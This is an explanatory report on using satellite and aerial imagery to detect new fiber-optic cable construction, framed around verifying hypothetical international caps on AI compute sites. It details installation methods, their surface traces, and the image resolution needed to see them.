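# Satellite and Aerial Imagery for Detecting New Fiber-Optic Cable Construction

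## Why would anyone look for new fiber from above?

Fiber-optic cable carries data as pulses of light through thin strands of glass. Long-distance cable usually runs underground, often beside a highway, so a company building a new route has to dig, bore or plow across country. The work disturbs soil and pavement, and cameras and radars on satellites and aircraft can sometimes record the disturbance. Detecting new fiber from above means finding those traces in images and distinguishing them from those of water mains, gas lines and farm drains.

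One reason to look for new fiber comes from proposals to limit artificial intelligence by treaty. Training a leading AI model takes at least tens of thousands of specialized chips working together. These chips sit in buildings that draw a great deal of power, so computing power is one of the few inputs to AI that an outsider can hope to count. A treaty might cap the computing power of each AI compute site, meaning a data center or campus with enough AI chips to matter under the agreement. However, several permitted sites can get around such a cap by training one model together if fast enough fiber connects them.

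Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how a training run that needs 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could be split across 20 data centers with 5,000 chips each. Each data center would draw about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and a state could probably hide a building of that size. Even if the split made the run 30% more expensive, a government set on cheating could afford it. Other researchers had already named this "structured training", after the financial practice of breaking up a large payment to stay under a reporting limit.

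If the buildings are legal, or too small to find, the cable between them may be what exposes a violation. An agreement could require its parties to report every inter-site link, meaning every fiber connection that lets two or more AI compute sites work on one training run. A newly built path that a party failed to report would be an undeclared route, and satellite or aerial imagery might show the digging.

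No agreement of this kind is in force. In September 2026 the American and Chinese presidents agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) describes both as confidence-building measures without enforcement or verification. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The two leaders then met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should take part in any military decision that uses AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Neither side had explained how this would work by November 28, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. None of these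 arrangements, as reported, caps a site's computing power or requires anyone to declare a cable.

### How large a link?

*Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* is a design study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI. It describes a single training run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than the capacity of the largest power plant in the United States. Epoch AI split the run across 23 hypothetical data centers in the eastern half of the country, connected by about 4,800 km of fiber. Each data center would be near an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, so all 23 would comply with a cap of one gigawatt per site.

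The sites would share the work using data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model, processes part of a large batch of training text, and computes a gradient, which is a list of small corrections to the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The sites then pass their gradients around a ring, combine them, and apply the same correction to every copy before starting the next batch. In Epoch AI's scenario, the model has 72 trillion parameters and a batch takes about five seconds, so the exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second to keep the delay under 5%.

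Light covers 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds, so distance accounts for only a small part of that quarter second. Sending the large volume of data takes most of the time. Epoch AI calculated that each pair of neighboring sites would need 6 petabits per second in both directions, 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. About 120 pairs of fibers could carry it.

The whole network would cost about $410 million, with about $290 million for fiber and $120 million for switches. This adds less than 1% to the cost of building the data centers. Underground installation costs roughly $53,000 per kilometer, while the cable itself costs only $6,700, so installation makes up nearly nine-tenths of the fiber cost. A builder who can use existing cable avoids most of that cost, along with the digging that a satellite might have seen.

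Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data center in Atlanta, which began operating in October 2025, to a sister site in Wisconsin over a dedicated network so that the two can train models as one system, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts the sites roughly 700 miles apart. It is hard to judge how much digging the link took. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports over 120,000 new fiber miles across the United States in a year, but fiber miles normally count every strand in a cable separately, so a single 240-strand cable would reach that total in 500 miles. Also, only some of the network's fiber was new. Microsoft had acquired the rest years earlier and repurposed it, so imagery taken in 2025 would not have shown it being laid.

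### Would anyone need to link sites?

There are good reasons to think that links between sites will not matter much. Epoch AI itself expects developers to prefer a single very large campus where they can get one. Long links add points of failure, complicate the engineering, and need permits in every state they cross. A future training method might also require more communication than distant sites can manage. Crusoe, a data-center developer, says that the 1.8-gigawatt campus it is building in Wyoming could grow to 10 gigawatts. A 10-gigawatt campus could hold the entire run in Epoch AI's example, including pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text. Pretraining is the hardest stage to split across sites.

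Limited power pushes developers to spread training across distant sites, even if they would prefer to keep it in one place. Epoch AI reports that American utilities take over 55 months to process a request to connect a load of 200 megawatts or more, and utilities hesitate to build transmission lines for a customer who may go bankrupt. Smaller sites in different regions can use spare capacity that already exists. Microsoft cites land and power as its reasons for putting the second Fairwater site so far from the first, and calls spreading the work "at this point necessary". As early as September 2024, *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were extending their training from one site to several campuses, with power and permits among the constraints. However, Epoch AI forecasts that training runs up to about a gigawatt will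 use single sites, while runs above 10 gigawatts will use linked ones.

All of this applies to companies that are free to build as they like. Under a treaty that capped each site, a giant campus would be illegal or at least inspected, so its advantages would matter little to a cheater. Scher and Thiergart expect large training runs to stay in a few big data centers as long as they are unrestricted, and expect anyone evading a ban to turn to covert, widely distributed training.

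Changes in training methods raise a more awkward objection. Developers now use much of their computing power to generate synthetic data and to run reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. Both are easier to spread across sites than pretraining is. Researchers have also found ways to synchronize distant copies of a model less often. Each advance makes it easier to get around a cap on single sites, but also reduces the bandwidth an evader needs between sites, perhaps to a level that existing cable can carry.

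### Digging, not data

Imagery can show a crew laying cable, but not the data the cable later carries. It also shows little or nothing when two sites start using dark fiber (fiber already in the ground but not yet lit by any equipment), because most of the connection work happens indoors. The only outdoor work may be a short spur from each site to the nearest cable.

A cheater might be able to link data centers without digging, by using fiber already in the ground. WhiteFiber (2026), a company that sells computing capacity for AI, says it joined two data centers into one cluster over 83 km of dark fiber and reached 111 terabits per second in an R&D test. That is a vendor's claim about its own product, and the rate is only about a fiftieth of what Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt run would need. But that run would train a model far larger than any now known. The largest model with published training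 details that Epoch AI could cite has 2 trillion parameters. Scaling the bandwidth down in proportion gives about 170 terabits per second, or four fiber pairs. A state that owns a telephone network might well have four unused pairs.

A longer but less clear example comes from Internet2, which runs a network for American universities. James Deaton, one of its vice presidents, reports a finished connection for AI research between two data centers 300 km apart, carrying 57.6 terabits per second on a single pair of fiber strands. The plan is to connect five sites over more than 3,400 km, at over 138 terabits per second. Deaton credits the result to new optical equipment and doesn't mention construction, so it is unclear whether any of the 3,400 km needed a new trench.

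A search from above can therefore help detect someone evading a cap by laying new fiber, but not someone using existing fiber. Its value depends on how much suitable fiber already runs between the sites, which a verifier would have to learn from maps, company records or informants.

### What the verification proposals say

Writers on AI verification have given overhead imagery a modest role, nearly always to find buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight proposals for international agreements. Six include satellite surveillance and five include surveillance from aircraft, in each case to find hidden computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites are reliable for finding facilities above 10 megawatts but doubtful for smaller ones. Scher and Thiergart's 6-megawatt sites would be below that threshold.

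Their tables don't mention fiber construction, but they merge related methods, so a passing remark about cables in one of the eight proposals could have been left out. The closest entry, which appears in five of the proposals, is a limit on bandwidth or latency, which would be applied to the hardware and wouldn't involve searching the cable route. In Scher and Thiergart's version, groups of 128 chips might keep fast connections among themselves, while inspectors limit each group's outside connection to a rate that is fast enough for answering users' questions but too slow for exchanging gradients. Where inspectors have access, this seems a better way to deal with linked sites than looking for trenches in photographs, but it doesn't help with undeclared sites.

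The other proposals also don't make the case for watching cable routes, so it has to draw on evidence from outside AI policy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates satellite detection of new data centers, chip factories and power infrastructure as highly feasible within a year, but warns that images are unlikely to separate AI data centers from other kinds. It also lists geophysical sensing of underground construction, but for finding buried data centers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its scheme on six layers of checks, from security features in chips to interviews with staff, and treats satellite and aerial images as a less robust supplement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on the fact that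 large data centers need transmission lines, which are easy to see from orbit because they seldom run underground. Fiber often does. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) studies a more unusual way to cheat and examines how to detect the submerged machines by heat, sound and sight.

### Terms for judging a search

Discussions of what satellites can detect often use ground sample distance (GSD), the width on the ground of one image pixel. A smaller GSD means a sharper picture. At a GSD of 3 meters, everything in a 3-meter square blends into one pixel, while at 30 centimeters the same square contains 100 pixels.

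The revisit interval is the time between two opportunities for a satellite, or a group of satellites, to image the same place. A clear look is a cloud-free satellite or aerial image that is sharp enough for the task. A place with a revisit interval of one day can still go weeks without one, because the operator may point the camera elsewhere or cloud may cover the ground.

A detection system's recall is the share of real events that it finds, and its precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. Suppose a country contains ten undeclared routes, and a system raises 400 alerts, of which eight are correct and each identifies a different route. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 2%, so analysts spend nearly all their time on false alarms.

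Lawful construction would trigger many alerts. *Zayo locks in fiber supply as AI infrastructure demand intensifies* (Tomás, 2026) reports that Zayo, an American fiber company, plans 15,000 new route miles by 2030. More than 8,000 of those miles are long-haul fiber that Zayo is adding with Nvidia, and that plan includes six new long-haul routes, according to *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2026). Even if a system detected all of this digging correctly, someone would still have to compare its alerts with a list of what the builders had reported to find an undeclared route.

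## How is fiber installed, and what does each method disturb?

By November 2025, Zayo had finished a 622-mile (about 1,000 km) fiber route from Reno, Nevada, through Prineville, Oregon, to Umatilla, near the Washington border (Telecom Ramblings, *Zayo Finishes Inland Route to Pacific Northwest*, 2025). Part of the route crosses federal land, so the Bureau of Land Management had to estimate the disturbance before it could let Zayo dig. Its *Zayo Prineville–Reno Fiber-Optic Project Environmental Assessment* (2022) covers 93 miles (150 km) and gives dimensions for three common ways of burying long-distance cable. NTIA (2023), the federal telecommunications agency that helped pay for the project, adopted the same assessment. The figures describe what Zayo planned to do, and the finished work may differ in places.

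Along most of the route, Zayo planned to bury a bundle of three conduits, the plastic pipes that crews pull cable through. Each pipe is 3.2 cm across and lies about 90 cm down. Some stretches in northern California were to get four, five or six conduits, but the digging would be no wider. An observer therefore can't use the size of the surface trace to judge how much cable a route could hold.

Zayo planned to run the conduits 1.5 to 2.4 meters from the edge of existing roads, mostly through ground that earlier roadwork had disturbed. The Bureau of Land Management assumed that crews would need a strip 6 meters wide, or about 230 acres (93 hectares) over the 150 km. Machines would drive over most of that strip, but a trench 30 cm wide along the whole route would break only about 4.6 hectares of soil, a twentieth of the total. Zayo also planned not to clear or level any land for parking machines,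 and to leave equipment overnight in one place for only a day or two.

### Plowing and trenching

In cable plowing, a machine pulls a vibrating blade through the soil to cut a narrow slit. In the same pass, it lays conduit in the slit through a chute on the back of the blade. Soil then falls back over the slit, and the crew can pack it down as the machine moves. The Bureau of Land Management expected plowing to leave "essentially no exposed dirt" and to disturb less ground than the other methods.

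The crew doesn't have to pile up soil, and each stretch of ground is open only while the machine passes. The machine leaves a thin seam with its tracks on either side. Next to a road, the crew may also leave a strip of fresh soil or gravel that it brought in to restore the surface.

Plowing needs soil that is fairly free of rocks. Where the ground is too hard, crews use open trenching, which means digging a continuous slot, laying the conduit in it, and refilling it. Zayo planned a trench 30 cm wide and 90 cm deep, and wider where crews had to remove large boulders. Crews would dig with excavators, fitted with hammers or rock saws where necessary, and set the soil aside within the strip. After laying the conduit, they would push the soil back and compact it with vibrating plates attached to the excavators. If the original soil was unsuitable, they would truck in other material.

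A trench of this size produces about 0.28 cubic meters of soil per meter of length. Loose soil takes up more room than packed soil, so the heap beside the trench would be perhaps a meter and a half wide and half a meter high. Together, the trench and heap would form a strip of bare earth nearly two meters wide during the work, about six times the width of the trench.

A crew that digs and refills a trench in the same shift never has more than a day's progress open, which might be a few hundred meters. ITU, the United Nations agency that sets telecommunication standards, describes a low-impact trenching technique for local networks in which the crew completes every step within a day. A crew on a remote road has less reason to refill the trench quickly, although an open trench is a hazard to traffic and livestock and can fill with rain.

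### Drilling under obstacles

Horizontal directional drilling (HDD) installs conduit without cutting the surface between two points. A crew digs a small pit at each end, and a drill rig at the first pit pushes a steerable head underground toward the second. The crew then pulls the conduit into the hole. Drilling mud, a mixture of water and clay, keeps the hole open and carries out the loosened soil.

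The Bureau of Land Management estimated each pit at 4 to 6 square feet, about half a square meter, which a crew can dig with hand tools or a small backhoe. The rig and its mud equipment sit on the surface and take up considerably more room than the pit. Under streams, the conduit was to pass at least 3 meters below the depth to which floodwater might scour the bed. The pits had to be at least 15 to 23 meters from the feature being crossed, on each side, so even a bore under a narrow creek would be more than 30 meters long.

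If the pressure in the hole is too high, the surrounding rock can crack and let drilling mud rise to the surface, which drillers call a frac-out. Zayo needed a cleanup plan for frac-outs.

A rural route can require a lot of drilling because obstacles are so common. Between Fort Rock, Oregon, and Reno, the assessment lists 426 places where the conduit crosses a culvert (a pipe that carries water under a road) and 42 where it hangs from a bridge. The count is uncertain, because a table of crossings by district in the same document adds up to 704. Crews could pass over some culverts with an ordinary shallow cut, but even if they drilled under all 426, the pits would cover less than 500 square meters in total, about the area of a basketball court.

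### Cutting pavement

In towns, open trenching blocks streets and leaves a wide patch to repave. Microtrenching disturbs less. A crew saws a slot a few centimeters wide in the pavement, lays small ducts or cable in it, and seals it. ITU's 2003 standard for the method, *Micro-trench installation technique*, remains in force under a new number. ITU attributes microtrenching's appeal to its speed, low cost and limited disruption to traffic, which also make it easier to get a permit.

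The duct manufacturer Emtelle describes the steps in a brochure. A cutting machine makes a slot slightly wider than the ducts and removes the material either as it cuts or afterwards. The crew then clears out debris and water. If the bottom is rough, the crew adds at least 2.5 cm of sand and compacts it before laying the ducts. The equipment takes up about one lane of the road, and the work leaves a long, thin line of sealant or new asphalt.

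That line can be wider where the pavement is already cracked, because cutting into it tends to break out more material than intended, according to *Micro trenches (NG6.6)*, guidance from HAUC UK, the committee that represents British highway authorities and utilities. The crew would then probably have to repair the road as it would for a wider trench. According to the same guidance, crews install the cable after the ducts are in place, and this shouldn't affect the repaired surface. The saw cut therefore shows when the duct route was built, but the cable may be installed later.

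### Poles and existing conduit

Hanging cable on poles is a standard alternative to burying it. ITU's *Installation of optical fibre cables in the access network* gives guidance on this method for local networks, as well as on ducts and direct burial. A crew drives along the road with a reel of cable and a truck with a lifting bucket, attaching the cable to each pole. If the poles are already there, nobody has to dig. A new line needs one hole per pole, so 100 km of poles 50 meters apart would need about 2,000 holes.

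Cable on poles is exposed to wind, ice and fire. The Bureau of Land Management cites fire and windstorms as reasons for wanting a backup route, and Converge Digest's *Zayo to open dark fiber route via Prineville, OR* (2018) reported that the line would be fully underground, although the plans include attaching some cable to bridges. Power companies also put fiber on high-voltage transmission lines, sometimes inside the wire that runs along the top of the towers. Such fiber could provide a hidden link between large AI compute sites, which need transmission lines anyway.

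Pulling cable through existing conduit disturbs the least of any method. A crew opens two access boxes along the route, sets up a reel at one, and pulls the cable through with a winch or blows it through with compressed air. The crew then closes the lids and moves on to the next pair. On Zayo's route the boxes are 760 to 1,070 meters apart, so the only activity above ground is a few vehicles parked at those points.

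This is a problem for a verifier even when the original digging was lawful and declared. A company that buries three conduits and fills one with cable can fill the remaining two conduits years later. The 120 fiber pairs in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example would fit in a single cable. An analyst who saw the trench would know that a path connects two places, but not how many cables are in it or when someone added them.

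### What stays on the surface

Buried cable needs regular access points. Zayo's crews were to bury a fiberglass box, called a handhole or vault, about every 800 to 1,100 meters. Technicians join and store cable in these boxes, which measure about 0.9 by 1.2 meters and have lids level with the ground. The Bureau of Land Management expected 144 to 202 of them on its land and controlled the color of the lids. It also required a marker sign about every 150 meters, or nearly 1,000 signs over the 150 km, to warn anyone who might dig there.

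A builder who wanted to hide a route could leave out the safety signs and accept the risk that a farmer cuts the cable. Leaving out amplifiers would be harder, because light fades as it travels through glass and long routes need equipment at intervals to boost it. Telecom Ramblings counts 13 amplifier sites on the finished route, or about one every 70 km. Each site typically has a small hut and a power supply, and it stays for as long as the route operates.

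Once the cable is working, crews have little reason to return. Zayo expected to visit only after an outage or damage, and to work at the access boxes without building new roads.

### How builders choose

Builders generally plow where they can, because it is fast and leaves little to repair. They tend to trench through rock and to drill where they meet paved roads, streams or unstable slopes. Drilling needs a fairly straight approach on each side of the obstacle. Zayo planned to consider plowing instead where a culvert was so deep that drilling under it would be very complex. If there wasn't enough room beside the road to drill under a waterway, the crew would lay the conduit in the roadbed with an arm mounted on the side of its machine.

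Archaeological remains can also affect the choice of method. The Bureau of Land Management lists trenching as an option for areas with cultural remains, and the Klamath Tribes asked for it to be available. This is probably because people can see what comes out of an open trench, while a plow may cut through a buried site without anyone noticing.

Permits affect a cable's route more than its installation method. A road already has a public strip of land along each side, so following it reduces the number of landowners and agencies a builder must deal with. Even so, review can take years. Zayo announced its route in February 2018, the government was still collecting comments on the federal section in March 2020, and the assessment came out in March 2022. Construction on that section was expected to take about ten months. An ordinary American route therefore appears in public files long before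 anyone digs, although a government hiding a link from its treaty partners wouldn't publish one.

A long route usually mixes several methods. According to comments by the Desert Tortoise Council (2023), a conservation group, Vero Fiber Networks proposed a line from Reno to Las Vegas, mainly along highways, with the buried portions installed by plowing, trenching or boring. For Zayo's route, the Bureau of Land Management expected "much of the alignment" to need trenching, but gave no mileage for each method. It deferred the choice of method until Zayo had reviewed the soil and geology of each stretch.

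There seems to be no public figure for the share of recent long-haul routes that crews plowed, trenched or drilled, and none for routes between data centers. Zayo's long-haul line may also have connected data centers, since Converge Digest reported that its main customer was a "webscale" company, the industry's term for the largest internet and cloud businesses. Contractors probably know the split for their own projects because the methods differ widely in cost.

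### A 100 km example

Suppose a builder connects two AI compute sites with 100 km of new conduit through farmland. Crews plow 60 km, trench 30 km where the ground is stony, and use HDD for 10 km under roads and streams.

The assessment of Zayo's route gives widths but no daily rate for any single method, so the rates here are assumptions: 2 km a day for plowing, 400 meters for trenching and 150 meters for HDD. Other assumptions are that the plow breaks a strip 10 cm wide, each bore is 200 meters long, and a drilling crew uses about 90 square meters at each end. The 6-meter strip, the 30 cm trench and the half-square-meter pits come from Zayo's plan.

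| Method | Length | Ground the crew uses | Soil it breaks | Crew-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cable plowing | 60 km | 37 hectares | 0.6 hectares | 30 |
| Open trenching | 30 km | 18 hectares | 0.9 hectares | 75 |
| HDD | 10 km | 0.9 hectares | under 0.01 hectares | 67 |
| Total | 100 km | 56 hectares | 1.5 hectares | 172 |

If three crews work at the same time, one on each method, they finish in 75 working days, or 15 weeks. A single crew would take about eight months. The average is roughly 580 meters per crew-day, close to the rate in Zayo's schedule of 150 km in ten months, which is about 680 meters per working day. This is only a rough check, because the schedule doesn't give the number of crews.

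Crews break the soil on less than 3% of the ground they use. The work is spread over months, and crews spend little time in most places. At 2 km a day, the plow covers 100 meters in under half an hour. A trenching crew might have 400 meters of trench open by the afternoon and refill it by evening, while the pits for a 200-meter bore stay open for a day or two. The finished route has roughly 95 to 130 access boxes, up to 650 marker signs, and probably one amplifier site.

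The split matters more than any other number here. If half of the plowed stretch were too rocky for the blade, trenching that half would add 60 crew-days and raise the area of broken soil to 2.1 hectares. A builder who cared more about secrecy than money could instead drill the whole 100 km. This would take one rig 667 working days, or more than two and a half years, but ten rigs could finish in 67. The job would need up to 1,000 pits, covering about 560 square meters in total.

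The table below compares all six methods. All of its daily rates are assumptions meant to give a sense of scale. Dimensions for trenching, plowing and HDD follow Zayo's plan.

| Method | Cut | Space the crew uses | Main equipment | Daily progress (assumed) | How long a stretch stays open | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open trenching | 30 cm wide, 90 cm deep | 6-meter strip | Excavator, rock saw or hammer, compactor | 400 m | Hours to days | Refilled strip, access boxes, markers |
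| Cable plowing | Narrow slit, 90 cm deep | 6-meter strip | Machine with vibrating blade, conduit reel | 2 km | Minutes | Thin seam, machine tracks, access boxes, markers |
| HDD | Half-square-meter pit at each end | Work area at each end | Drill rig, mud equipment, small backhoe | 150 m | One or two days (pits only) | Refilled pits, access boxes, markers |
| Microtrenching | A few centimeters wide, shallow | About one traffic lane | Pavement saw, duct reel | 500 m | Up to a day | Sealed line in the pavement |
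| Hanging on poles | None, or one hole per new pole | Roadside | Bucket truck, cable reel | 2 km | No trench | Cable and any new poles |
| Existing conduit | None | Parking space at access boxes | Cable reel, winch or air compressor | 3 km | No trench | Nothing new |

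## What image detail does it take to see the work?

Most marks that fiber crews leave are narrower than a pixel in free satellite imagery. A narrow mark can still show because its soil and the surrounding ground are averaged together in the pixel, making it slightly lighter or darker than its neighbors. An analyst can detect the mark if this difference is larger than the ordinary variation of the ground.

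### Lines narrower than a pixel

For a strip that runs straight across a pixel, the shift is roughly:

change in brightness ≈ (width of strip ÷ GSD) × contrast

Contrast here means the difference between the share of sunlight the strip reflects and the share the ground beside it reflects. If dug soil reflects 25% and the grass around it 10%, the contrast is 0.15.

With that contrast, a 1.5-meter-wide strip of bare soil changes a 10-meter pixel by 0.0225 and a 3-meter pixel by 0.075. A 5 cm wide microtrench changes a 30 cm pixel by 0.025, so it is about as faint in a 30 cm image as the bare strip is in a 10-meter image. The table applies the same formula to other widths.

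| Mark | 10 m pixel | 3 m pixel | 50 cm pixel | 30 cm pixel | 10 cm pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare strip, 1.5 m | 0.0225 | 0.075 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Refilled trench, 30 cm | 0.0045 | 0.015 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Plow seam, 10 cm | 0.0015 | 0.005 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Microtrench, 5 cm | 0.0008 | 0.0025 | 0.015 | 0.025 | 0.075 |

These numbers are illustrative. Contrast depends on the soil, its moisture and the season, and it can be close to zero where a crew digs in an already bare field. If the strip straddles two rows of pixels, each row gets only part of the shift, and camera blur spreads it further.

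*Sentinel-2's Potential for Sub-Pixel Landscape Feature Detection* (2016) estimates how much of a pixel an object must fill to be detected. Sentinel-2 is a European satellite program whose free images have 10-meter pixels in their sharpest bands. The researchers took the colors of roads, crops, grass and other surfaces from real images and mixed them by computer in different proportions to find the smallest share of an object that they could distinguish from plain background with no more than 5% error. In their worked example, errors rose steeply once the object filled less than about 15% of the pixel, the share that a 1.5-meter-wide strip covers. After allowing for the camera's blur, they found that the narrowest detectable road was 3 meters wide.

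Much of the noise in such a test comes from the ground, because fields and roadsides vary in color. If that variation follows a bell curve, an error rate of 5% requires a shift of about 3.3 standard deviations. A shift of 0.0225 would stand out in a single pixel only if the standard deviation of the surroundings were less than about 0.007. A dry lake bed might be that even, but most roadsides probably aren't.

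A long line is easier to see because it changes many pixels in the same way. If the ground varies by 0.02, the shift in one pixel barely exceeds the noise. One kilometer of the strip crosses 100 pixels. Averaging them doesn't change the shift but divides the noise by 10, the square root of the number of pixels, so the shift is 11 times the noise. Over 400 meters, the daily progress assumed earlier for a trenching crew, the shift is still 7 times the noise.

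That is a best case, because variation on the ground isn't random. Furrows, fences and road edges also form long straight lines, and averaging strengthens them as well. An analyst who doesn't know where the trench is must test a huge number of possible lines, and some will look convincing by chance. Averaging also can't reveal the faintest marks. A plow seam 10 cm wide would have to run for about 44 km before its average shift in 10-meter pixels reached five times the noise, and small errors in placing the line would ruin the result well short of that distance.

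Comparing aligned images from before and after the work filters out many of the lines that were already there. Taleb, Boivin and colleagues warn in *Detection of Construction Sites Near Infrastructures Using Satellite Technologies* that poorly aligned pairs can produce many false alarms.

Tests on roads support the idea that lines are easier to find than isolated pixels. *Lane Boundary Geometry Extraction from Satellite Imagery* (2020) describes software that finds painted lane markings about one pixel wide by first picking out regions likely to contain a marking, then fitting a line through the candidate pixels. Lane markings are bright and run in predictable places, so they are easier to find than a trench across country.

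Combining images from different dates can also recover detail. Sirko, Brempong and colleagues (*High-Resolution Building and Road Detection from Sentinel-2*, 2023) trained a model to draw building and road outlines at 50 cm from several 10-meter images. Its building outlines scored 79.0% on a standard measure of overlap, against 85.5% for a model using sharp images. The method relies on buildings staying in place from one image to the next, but an open trench may last only a day.

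Large trenches show in 10-meter imagery. A Ukrainian outlet, the Center for Journalistic Investigations, found an unbroken Russian defensive trench in Sentinel-2 images, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Satellite imagery shows new 70-kilometer Russian trench in Zaporizhzhia Oblast*. Ukrinform's *Satellite imagery shows 70km ‘trench’ of Russians in Zaporizhzhia region* reported that the images showed digging began in early September 2022. Soldiers generally dig wider trenches than fiber crews do and leave them open, so this example doesn't establish what resolution is needed to detect cable construction.

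### What analysts can recognize

Image analysts use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS) to rate images by the tasks they can do with them. The scale runs from 0 for a useless image to 9 for the most detailed. Analysts needed it because resolution alone poorly predicted what they could interpret, according to *National imagery interpretability rating scales (NIIRS)* (1997). The IRARS Committee's *Civil NIIRS Reference Guide* extends the scale to civilian subjects. It defines "detect" as finding that something is present and "identify" as naming its type from visible detail.

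IEEE's *National Image Interpretability Rating Scales* (2022) matches each level to a range of ground resolved distance, roughly the smallest spacing at which an analyst can tell two objects apart. Pixels generally have to be smaller than that distance, so ground resolved distance differs from GSD. The table lists the tasks closest to fiber construction. The IRARS Committee derived the decimal ratings from formal evaluations.

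| Task | Level | Ground resolved distance |
|---|---|---|
| Detect traces of oil exploration, such as seismic survey lines, in arid country | 3.2 | 2.5–4.5 m |
| Detect recent cable scars between facilities (radar) | 4 | 1.2–2.5 m |
| Detect single truck tracks through grass | 4.3 | 1.2–2.5 m |
| Detect vehicle tracks through freshly plowed fields | 4.8 | 1.2–2.5 m |
| Identify a backhoe or bulldozer by type | 5.2 | 0.75–1.2 m |
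| Detect ditches less than 1 m wide | 5.3 | 0.75–1.2 m |
| Identify telephone or electric poles in residential areas | 5.4 | 0.75–1.2 m |
| Identify a manhole cover | 7.1 | 0.2–0.4 m |
| Identify a garden hose lying on the ground | 8.2 | 0.1–0.2 m |

The most relevant entry, on cable scars, comes from a radar scale dated August 1992. It is good evidence that analysts expected to see fresh cable digging in radar images with a resolved distance of 1.2 to 2.5 meters. However, the scale doesn't specify the scars' width or the soil type, and it places them "between facilities or command posts", where an analyst would already have a reason to look.

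The ratings are approximate. The IRARS Committee advises against reading much into differences of 0.1 or 0.2. Albedo, a satellite company, found errors in some entries ranging from −0.5 to +1.5 levels. Since each level roughly halves the resolved distance, an error of 1.5 levels would change that distance by a factor of nearly three.

Software may need much sharper images than these ratings suggest. *Segmentation of arbitrary features in very high resolution remote sensing imagery* (2024) proposes that pixels should be no wider than about a third of the detail that distinguishes an object. For small dirt roads among farmland, that detail was the tire tracks, 40 to 85 cm wide, which gives a limit of 13 to 28 cm. In practice, the software had great difficulty with most dirt roads once pixels were wider than 30 cm. By the same rule, mapping a 1.5-meter strip would take 50 cm pixels, a 30 cm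 trench 10 cm pixels, and a 5 cm microtrench pixels under 2 cm.

Surprisingly, analysts can detect truck tracks at level 4.3, while tire tracks are hard for software to detect in 30 cm pixels. This is probably partly because an analyst only has to notice a faint line in grass, while the software had to label every pixel and separate dirt tracks from soil of a similar color. Noticing a line is enough to justify ordering a sharper image, so the analysts' ratings seem more useful for starting a search, while the one-third rule seems more useful for judging how well software can trace a route on its own.

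### From 10 meters to 5 centimeters

In images with **10-meter pixels**, an open trench with its heap of soil is near the limit of detection. *Detecting Hardly Visible Roads in Low-Resolution Satellite Time Series Data* (Oehmcke, Vaz Salles and colleagues, 2019) describes roads less than 3 meters wide as practically impossible to detect at this resolution. Plow seams, refilled trenches, HDD pits and microtrenches are well below that limit. An excavator 3 meters wide and 8 meters long covers about a quarter of a pixel, so it might cause a slight change but would have no recognizable shape.

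The strip that vehicles drive over may matter more than the cut. It is 6 meters wide on Zayo's route, so even a weak contrast of 0.03 from flattened grass would change a 10-meter pixel by 0.018, almost as much as the bare soil would. This estimate holds only if vehicles mark the whole strip, and a crew working from a gravel shoulder might leave very little trace.

A line in a low-resolution image is hard to interpret. The Federation of American Scientists' 2026 study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* examines a data center under construction in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A Sentinel-2 image from October 2024 showed a dark line inside the site, which the analyst took as a sign of disturbed ground. A sharper image a month later showed that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

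**With 3-meter pixels**, the 1.5-meter strip fills half the width of a pixel and would probably show as a thin line on grass. A refilled trench would be much fainter, and a plow seam would be invisible unless the machine's tracks made it wider. An excavator would be a blob of a few pixels. The work area around an HDD pit would be a blob of about ten pixels if the crew used the 90 square meters assumed earlier, but the pit itself would be too small to see. A large cable reel, perhaps 2 meters across, would fill less than one pixel.

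Individual machines become recognizable in images with 50 cm pixels. In their trial along power lines near Paris, Taleb and colleagues confirmed groundworks using optical images with a resolution of 30 to 50 cm, and their software picked out excavators, trucks and other vehicles. They relied mainly on 30 cm images in built-up areas but accepted 50 cm in large fields. A single excavator sometimes appeared in a field before any digging was visible.

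An open trench and the soil heaped beside it would together be three or four pixels wide and easy to follow. Vehicle tracks in grass or soft soil should be visible, as should a row of new poles. A cable reel would be about four pixels across, which may be enough to see a round object on a trailer but not enough to tell what is wound around it.

At **30 cm per pixel**, a refilled trench is one pixel wide and should show as a line wherever the new soil differs in color from the old. A plow seam is only a third of a pixel wide, but it might show on even ground. An HDD pit is only about 70 cm across, or two to three pixels, and doesn't form a line that would help it stand out. A drill rig with its mud equipment would be a better clue than the pit.

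Software can find both lines and compact marks in soil. Carroll's *Unexploded Ordnance Is Scattered Across Ukraine’s Front Lines* describes an AI system at the University of Maryland that finds artillery craters in satellite images. Its developers are mapping millions of craters. Software for finding drilling pits would have far fewer examples to train on.

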